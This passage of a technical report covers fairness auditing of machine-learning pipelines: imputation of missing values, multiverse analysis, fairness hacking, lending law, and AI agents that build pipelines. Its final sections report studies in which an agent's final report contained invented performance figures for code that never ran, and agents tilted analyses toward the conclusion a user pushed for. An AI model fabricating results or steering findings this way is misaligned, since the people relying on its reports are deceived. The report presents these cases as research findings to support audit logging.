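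The results conflict less than the recommendations do. The 2019 finding about "fairer" rows concerns the outcomes in the data, not a model's predictions. Bhatti and colleagues object that those rows may look fairer because few people in either group had a good outcome. If 5% of one group and 3% of the other succeed, the gap is only two percentage points. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained models, filling in missing values usually improved accuracy, but more accurate models generally had larger disparities. They argued for filling them in because it gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness to choose from. In five of the six comparisons, all of the best combinations came from models trained on filled-in data.

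Differences in design probably explain much of the rest:

| | Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Bhatti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the blanks | Already in the data (4% to 20% of rows) | Created by the researchers, at a rate of 50% |
| Columns affected | Those that happened to have blanks | Those most useful for predicting the outcome |
| Ways of filling in | Mean or most common value | Most common value, regression or nearest neighbours |
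| Test data | Blanks filled in | Complete |

The test data may matter most. A model trained on complete rows has an advantage on a complete test set, because it learned from the same kind of data. Bhatti and colleagues' design suits a bank that will have every applicant's income when it uses the model, but the 2019 design is more realistic if applicants will continue to leave blanks.

Their way of creating MAR blanks also favoured deletion. Missingness depended only on the protected attribute, so deleting incomplete rows removed a random sample of each group. Ceccon and colleagues found that shrinking a group at random often does little harm, but deleting rows with real blanks rarely removes people at random. Filling half the values of an important column with one number also damages it badly, so simple imputation looks worse than it would with 5% missing.

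Neither team tested multiple imputation. Bhatti and colleagues left it out because, they say, no suitable method exists yet for combining fairness measures across several completed datasets. Their recommendation to use deletion is therefore based on a comparison with simple methods only. Following it would be risky where one group has many more missing values, unless the team doing so has checked whose records would be deleted.

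### A procedure for the auditor

**1. Missing values by group.** For each column, the auditor calculates the share of values missing in each group, then compares that share between people with good and bad outcomes within the group. *MissMecha* (2025), a Python package, calculates missing rates and runs Little's test, which checks whether the data are consistent with values being missing completely at random (MCAR). Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used this test to reject MCAR for all three of their datasets. The auditor should run the test on each group as well as on the whole file, because Jeong and colleagues show that values can be missing by chance within each group but not overall, or the reverse.

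**2. State the suspected mechanism in writing.** An auditor might write, "Self-employed applicants leave income blank because it varies from month to month, and more applicants in group B are self-employed." The missing incomes would be MAR if the file records who is self-employed and, among self-employed applicants, whether they leave it blank is unrelated to the amount they earn. The staff who collect the forms are the best people to ask why applicants leave income blank. The statement should also cover the period when the model will be in use.

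**3. Hide known values and compare the errors by group.** The auditor hides, say, a tenth of the recorded incomes in each group, choosing more from the kinds of people who often leave income blank. The team fills them in without seeing the answers, and the auditor compares the filled-in values with the true ones. In the worked example, a fill of 42 would on average be 8 too low for group A and 12 too high for group B.

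An auditor who compares methods only by average error can choose the wrong one. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Missing Value Imputation Algorithms* (2013) repeats the statistician Donald Rubin's warning that comparing each estimate with a single true value ignores uncertainty. For example, filling in group averages gives a lower squared error than filling in random draws, but puts nobody from group B over the cut-off. The auditor should therefore also compare the spread of the filled-in values, or the share above the cut-off, with that of the true values.

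Published rankings can suggest which methods to try. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* describes a comparison of six methods on ten datasets with values missing not at random (MNAR), in which chained equations did best at most missing rates. But the method that does best overall may do poorly for one group. The auditor should also train the model on data filled in by each leading method and compare the disparities in its predictions, because accurate estimates of missing values don't guarantee fair predictions.

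**4. Testing sensitivity to MNAR.** The auditor uses delta adjustment, which shifts the filled-in values by increasing amounts, and looks for how large a shift changes the conclusion. This step is needed because the masking test uses only people who gave an answer, so it can't show whether those who left a blank are different. Comparing several imputation methods doesn't show this either, since most of them assume MAR and could all be wrong in the same direction.

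In the worked example, suppose the bank fills in each group's blanks with random draws from that group's reported incomes, then adds δ to the filled-in incomes in group B. The income gap becomes 20 − 0.4δ. It would disappear only if δ were 50, meaning that people in group B who left their income blank earned 80 on average, compared with 30 for those who reported it. That is implausible, so the finding that group A earns more is robust.

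The approval gap is more sensitive. If *q* is the share of group B's 40 missing incomes that are really over 40, and group A's rate stays at 80%, the gap in percentage points is

80 − (12 + 40*q*) = 68 − 40*q*

It is 60 points if *q* is 20%, the same share as among people who answered, and falls below 50 once *q* passes 45%. The bank then has to judge whether people who left a blank could be more than twice as likely to earn over 40 as people who answered. When the missing column is one of many inputs, there is no such formula, so the team has to retrain the model and recompute the disparity for each value of δ. If plausible values of δ change the conclusion, the bank can ask a random sample of the people who left a blank for a payslip.

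## Testing the choices together and picking a pipeline

The tests so far change one step and keep the rest of the pipeline fixed. The effect of one choice often depends on the others, so a filter, an imputation method and an encoding that each did best in separate tests may not do best together.

### When a repair makes another fault worse

Labels cost money, so teams often use active learning, in which a program picks which people to label next. Some versions favour the group for which the model currently does worse, which could help correct underrepresentation, but Black and colleagues cite a study in which such methods made models less fair because the labels were biased.

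Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, compared five ways of choosing people to label, three of them designed to reduce disparities. They used the Adult data and treated high income as a proxy for something else, such as skill. To create a "true" label, they marked enough low-income women as skilled that the share of skilled people was the same among women and men. The methods had access only to the recorded incomes and acquired up to 200 labels.

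For one of the fairness-aware methods, as the data grew, the accuracy gap between women and men shrank when measured against the recorded labels but widened when measured against the true labels. The other four methods, including picking people at random, showed a similar pattern.

An invented example shows how both can happen. There are 100 men and 100 women, and 30 people in each group are skilled. The men's labels are all correct, but only 10 of the 30 skilled women have a positive label. The model never selects anyone unskilled.

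| | Little data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled men selected | 15 | 24 |
| Skilled women selected, correct label | 5 | 6 |
| Skilled women selected, wrong label | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy for men | 85% | 94% |
| Accuracy for women, by recorded labels | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy for women, by true labels | 80% | 77% |

As the model learns the recorded labels better, it stops selecting skilled women whose labels are wrong. The measured gap falls from 5 points to 1, while the true gap grows from 5 points to 17. The recorded labels also make women look like the better-served group, so a method that adds data on the worse-served group would add more data on men.

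Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,471 tweets that people had rated as offensive or not. For each tweet, they used the rating from the rater most biased against African American English. Both experiments were deliberately set up as bad cases, so they show that the repair can backfire but not how often it does. A team should still check its labels before paying for more of them.

Adding more fairness methods doesn't reliably help either. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, tested nine methods that act before, during or after training, and 50 combinations of them. On the Adult dataset, several larger combinations had a wider accuracy gap between groups than smaller ones.

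### Running every combination

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to see how far a result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. A bank could do it as follows:

1. List the choices and their options. The bank might have three ways to fill in blanks (the overall average, nearest neighbours or multiple imputation) and two rules for rows (keep everyone, or only applicants with at least a year of credit history). It might also have three encodings of occupation and four types of model. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 pipelines.
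2. Before seeing any results, fix the disparity measure, the groups, the people to test on and the lowest acceptable accuracy.
3. Train all 72 pipelines on the same data and measure each one's disparity. Repeat this on several random splits.
4. Look at the spread. If the gap in true positive rates runs from 14 to 17 points, none of these choices matters much. If it runs from 5 to 30, at least one does.
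5. Work out which choices account for the spread.

The last step uses analysis of variance. If *dᵢ* is the disparity of pipeline *i* and *d̄* is the average of all 72, the total variance is

*V* = (1/72) × Σ (*dᵢ* − *d̄*)²

To find the share due to the row rule alone, the auditor separately averages the results of the 36 pipelines that keep everyone and the 36 that don't, then divides the variance of those two averages by *V*. For a pair of choices, the auditor averages the results for each combination and subtracts the effect of each choice alone. The variance of the remainder, divided by *V*, is the share due to their interaction.

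Suppose the average gaps, in percentage points, are these, with 12 pipelines behind each of the six combinations:

| | Keep everyone | At least a year of history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Multiple imputation | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Average | 16 | 20 | 18 |

If *V* is 20, the row rule explains 4/20 = 20% of the variance. The method of filling in blanks explains none by itself, since all three methods average 18. The interaction between the two choices has a variance of 10.7, so it explains 53%. The other 27% comes from the encoding, the model and their interactions.

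An auditor who tested only the three ways of filling in blanks, with the one-year rule in place, would have recommended multiple imputation. If the bank then dropped the rule, multiple imputation would be the worst of the three.

### A test with 61,440 pipelines

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) brought this method to fairness research. They used census survey data to predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance, and varied nine choices. These included whether to use race and sex as inputs, which racial groups to drop from training, how to group ages and incomes, which model to train and where to set the cut-off. Combining the options gives 61,440 pipelines.

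Their measure was the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the between-group gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. With more than two groups, it uses the largest gap between any pair. It ranges from 0 (equal rates) to 1, and the pipelines covered that whole range. The measure correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19), so many pipelines performed about equally well but differed greatly in fairness.

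Nine choices have 511 possible separate and joint effects, but three effects explained 77% of the variance in fairness. The largest was whether the team drew the test set purely at random or matched it to the full data's mix of outcomes, races or both (37.5%), followed by the interaction of that choice with the cut-off (31.3%) and the cut-off alone (8.1%). Setting the cut-off at 10% of people gave the worst average fairness if the team had matched the test set on outcomes alone, and the best otherwise. No other effect explained as much as 1% of the variance.

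Surprisingly, the way of drawing the test set mattered more than the model. This may be partly due to the measure, which compared nine racial groups, the smallest with about 0.01% of the data. If a group has two insured people in the test set, its true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one tiny group can push the measure close to 1. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results, but each would have the same problem. An auditor should report every group's size and margin of error alongside the largest gap.

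### One model with 28 scores

Simson and colleagues then changed only how they evaluated the models. They compared either all nine racial groups with each other or white people with everyone else. They either kept small groups in the test set or left them out. They tested on either everybody or one of six subsets, such as residents of San Francisco or US citizens. This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 scores for each model.

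For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the main evaluation and 0, a perfect score, in another. Its developer could truthfully publish only the 0. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant.

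The tiny groups probably account for much of this range too, but that doesn't make the practice safer, because a company can exploit an unstable measure. An auditor can guard against this by agreeing on the evaluation in writing before anyone sees a score, and by asking for the results of all the reasonable alternatives. This takes little extra work because nobody has to retrain the model.

### Computing cost, chance and untouched data

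Training takes most of the computing time. If one pipeline takes two minutes, 72 pipelines on ten splits take 24 hours, but 61,440 pipelines on a single split take 85 days. Training a random sample of the pipelines can be enough. When Simson and colleagues analysed only 1% of their pipelines, the estimated shares of variance had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set, though the ranking of the minor choices was much less reliable (rank correlation 0.53). The sample has to be random because an automated search that concentrates on promising pipelines gives a distorted picture of the rest.

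Large comparisons also produce false positives. Comparing every pair of 72 pipelines takes 2,556 tests. If all the pipelines were equally fair, about 128 of those tests would still show a significant difference at the 5% level.

The pipeline with the smallest measured gap probably has a true gap larger than measured, because picking the smallest favors measurements that chance made too low. Suppose all 72 pipelines have a true gap of 15 points, and chance moves each measurement by a standard deviation of 5 points. If these errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about 3 points. Errors tend to go in the same direction when pipelines are tested on the same people, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

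The team should therefore compare the pipelines on validation data and use the test set once, on the pipeline it has chosen. If the team tries another pipeline because the result is disappointing, the test set has influenced the choice.

Simson and colleagues warn against just picking the combination with the best score. A sounder approach is to rule out pipelines that are illegal or indefensible, such as those that drop a racial group, and those below the agreed accuracy, then look among the rest for options that keep the gap small whatever the other choices are. In the bank's table, the gap varies by only 4 points between the two row rules with nearest neighbours, but by 12 with the overall average. The overall average is still the better choice if the bank is sure it will keep everyone.

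### What the grid leaves out

Each choice's share of the variance depends on which options the auditor lists. If the bank added a fourth imputation method that set every missing income to zero, the gap might jump, and imputation would then look important. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) relays the criticism that most multiverse analyses don't justify their options. The auditor should write down why each option is reasonable and who judged it so.

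All 72 pipelines also start from the same file, which lacks the applicants the bank turned away years ago and the loans that other lenders never reported. If the label is biased, all 72 may wrongly show a small gap, so their agreement is weak evidence of fairness. Li and colleagues found that biased labels can make the less fair of two models look fairer. An auditor who has a second label or a second source for group membership can add it to the grid as another choice, which would at least show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

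### The search at Upstart

The investigation of the lender Upstart was a search of this kind in which only the model's inputs varied. It found a fairer model that performed somewhat worse. The law firm Relman Colfax argued that the loss in performance was small enough to count the two models as equivalent, but there is no settled rule for how large a loss is acceptable.

The investigators had ruled out standard fairness algorithms because of the legal risk. Some of those algorithms train separate models for different groups or use race to adjust predictions, and a lender that treats applicants differently by race may be breaking the law.

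Black and colleagues think a wider search would have worked better for two reasons. Trying sets of inputs one after another is slow, because even 20 inputs allow about a million combinations. And the gap may have come from another part of the pipeline, such as the label or the handling of missing data, where a change might have reduced accuracy less. They also think a wider search need not raise the legal problem, because the investigators would use race only to compare finished models.

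The search followed the disparate-impact doctrine as it stood at the time. If a model had unequal effects and a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business equally well, the law could require the lender to adopt it.

As of December 2026, that duty is less certain because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Borrowers can still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself forbids disparate impact. Lower courts have often allowed such claims, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows them, and some appeals courts have left the question open. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. A lender that stops looking for fairer models therefore still risks a lawsuit.

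### When an AI agent builds the pipeline

An AI agent can now take a file and a short instruction, write the code for a whole pipeline, run it and improve it. It makes many of the choices this report covers without a person deciding on them.

Missing values are a risk. Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Pipeline*, asked language models to clean a table of 100 property records containing deliberate errors. Some missing values were blank cells, and others were written as −1 or "Unknown" to test whether the models would recognise them. Some models did well on parts of the work, but results varied by task and dataset. A zero that means "not reported" would presumably be harder to spot than a −1, since nothing in the table marks it as missing.

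In *FairAgent*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a tool that fills in missing values with methods suited to each column, including averages for each demographic group. They set a maximum disparity of 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01, for models trained on Adult and a dataset of law students, and the tool met that target in all 40 reported results. However, they did not test the imputation separately. A group's average can be a worse guess than the overall average, so a small final disparity doesn't show that the tool filled in the missing values well.

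Data on group membership causes problems even when it is complete. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten language models to write pipelines for tasks such as credit scoring and told them they could use any of the listed columns. The models used sensitive columns, such as race and sex, as inputs in about 88% of cases. They could leave columns out. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89% of the sensitive columns but only 11% of irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour. Using race as an input does not always widen a gap between groups, and removing it often fails to close one. But it may be illegal for a lender to use race, and the person who asked for the pipeline may never read the code.

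In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build a skin cancer classifier from more than 17,000 images, and ran each agent 28 times. A quarter of the runs had no fairness instructions. The others had increasingly specific ones, up to a list of suggested methods. The researchers then measured the classifiers' disparities on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin.

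The agents' pipelines were less accurate and less fair than the best expert-written ones, and varied much more from run to run. With the most specific instruction, all seven of AIDE's pipelines measured fairness and included steps to improve it, often by giving more weight to under-represented skin tones, but this did not help. For the darkest skin, the classifiers often did little better than guessing, and extra weight can't make up for a model that has learned almost nothing about a group. In some early runs, none of AIDE's code worked, yet its final report contained invented performance figures.

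Dividing the work among several agents has its own risks. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) found less bias when the first agents correctly defined what the code should and should not consider. But they also saw worse results than with no fairness instruction at all, and suggest that when several agents share responsibility for fairness, none of them may address it.

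Agents also make selective reporting much easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyse three datasets 4,946 times. One of the questions was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. On each dataset, agents given the same question reached opposite conclusions. Agents urged to find support for the hypothesis supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible.

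A second AI reviewed every run and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those in which the user had pushed the agent to support the hypothesis. This narrowed the differences but did not remove them, because many of the conflicting analyses were defensible. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect.

These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents write more reliable code, so they probably have fewer failed runs for which they invent results. Steering may not decline in the same way, since a more capable agent can also try more pipelines until one gives the answer its user wants.

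### What the auditor should log

The agent's summary is a poor record of what it did. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decision" for a choice that is in the code but missing from the report, such as a line that drops applicants over 75. Their method finds silent decisions by linking every choice to the lines of code that carry it out and to any sentence in the report that mentions it.

| What to log | What the auditor can check |
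|---|---|
| Every prompt, word for word | Whether the user pushed for a particular result |
| The model's version and settings | Whether another model reaches the same conclusion |
| The full transcript, with code, output and failed runs | Whether the reported figures come from code that ran |
| Every pipeline the agent tried, with its scores | Whether the final one is the best of 3 or of 3,000 |
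| Each choice about the data, with its line of code | Which decisions the report leaves out |
| Rows kept and values treated as missing, by group | Whether the agent deleted more people from one group or misread a code such as −1 |
| Every use of the test data | Whether the final score comes from untouched data |

Bertran and colleagues gave their AI reviewer full transcripts for the same reason, and want researchers to publish their prompts with their code and data. The record of test data matters most when an agent improves its pipeline after each score, because such an agent can overfit the data even if each step is sound. It is safest to keep the test data where the agent can't access it. The auditor can then rerun the final script, confirm that it reproduces the reported disparity, and measure the disparity once on the test data.
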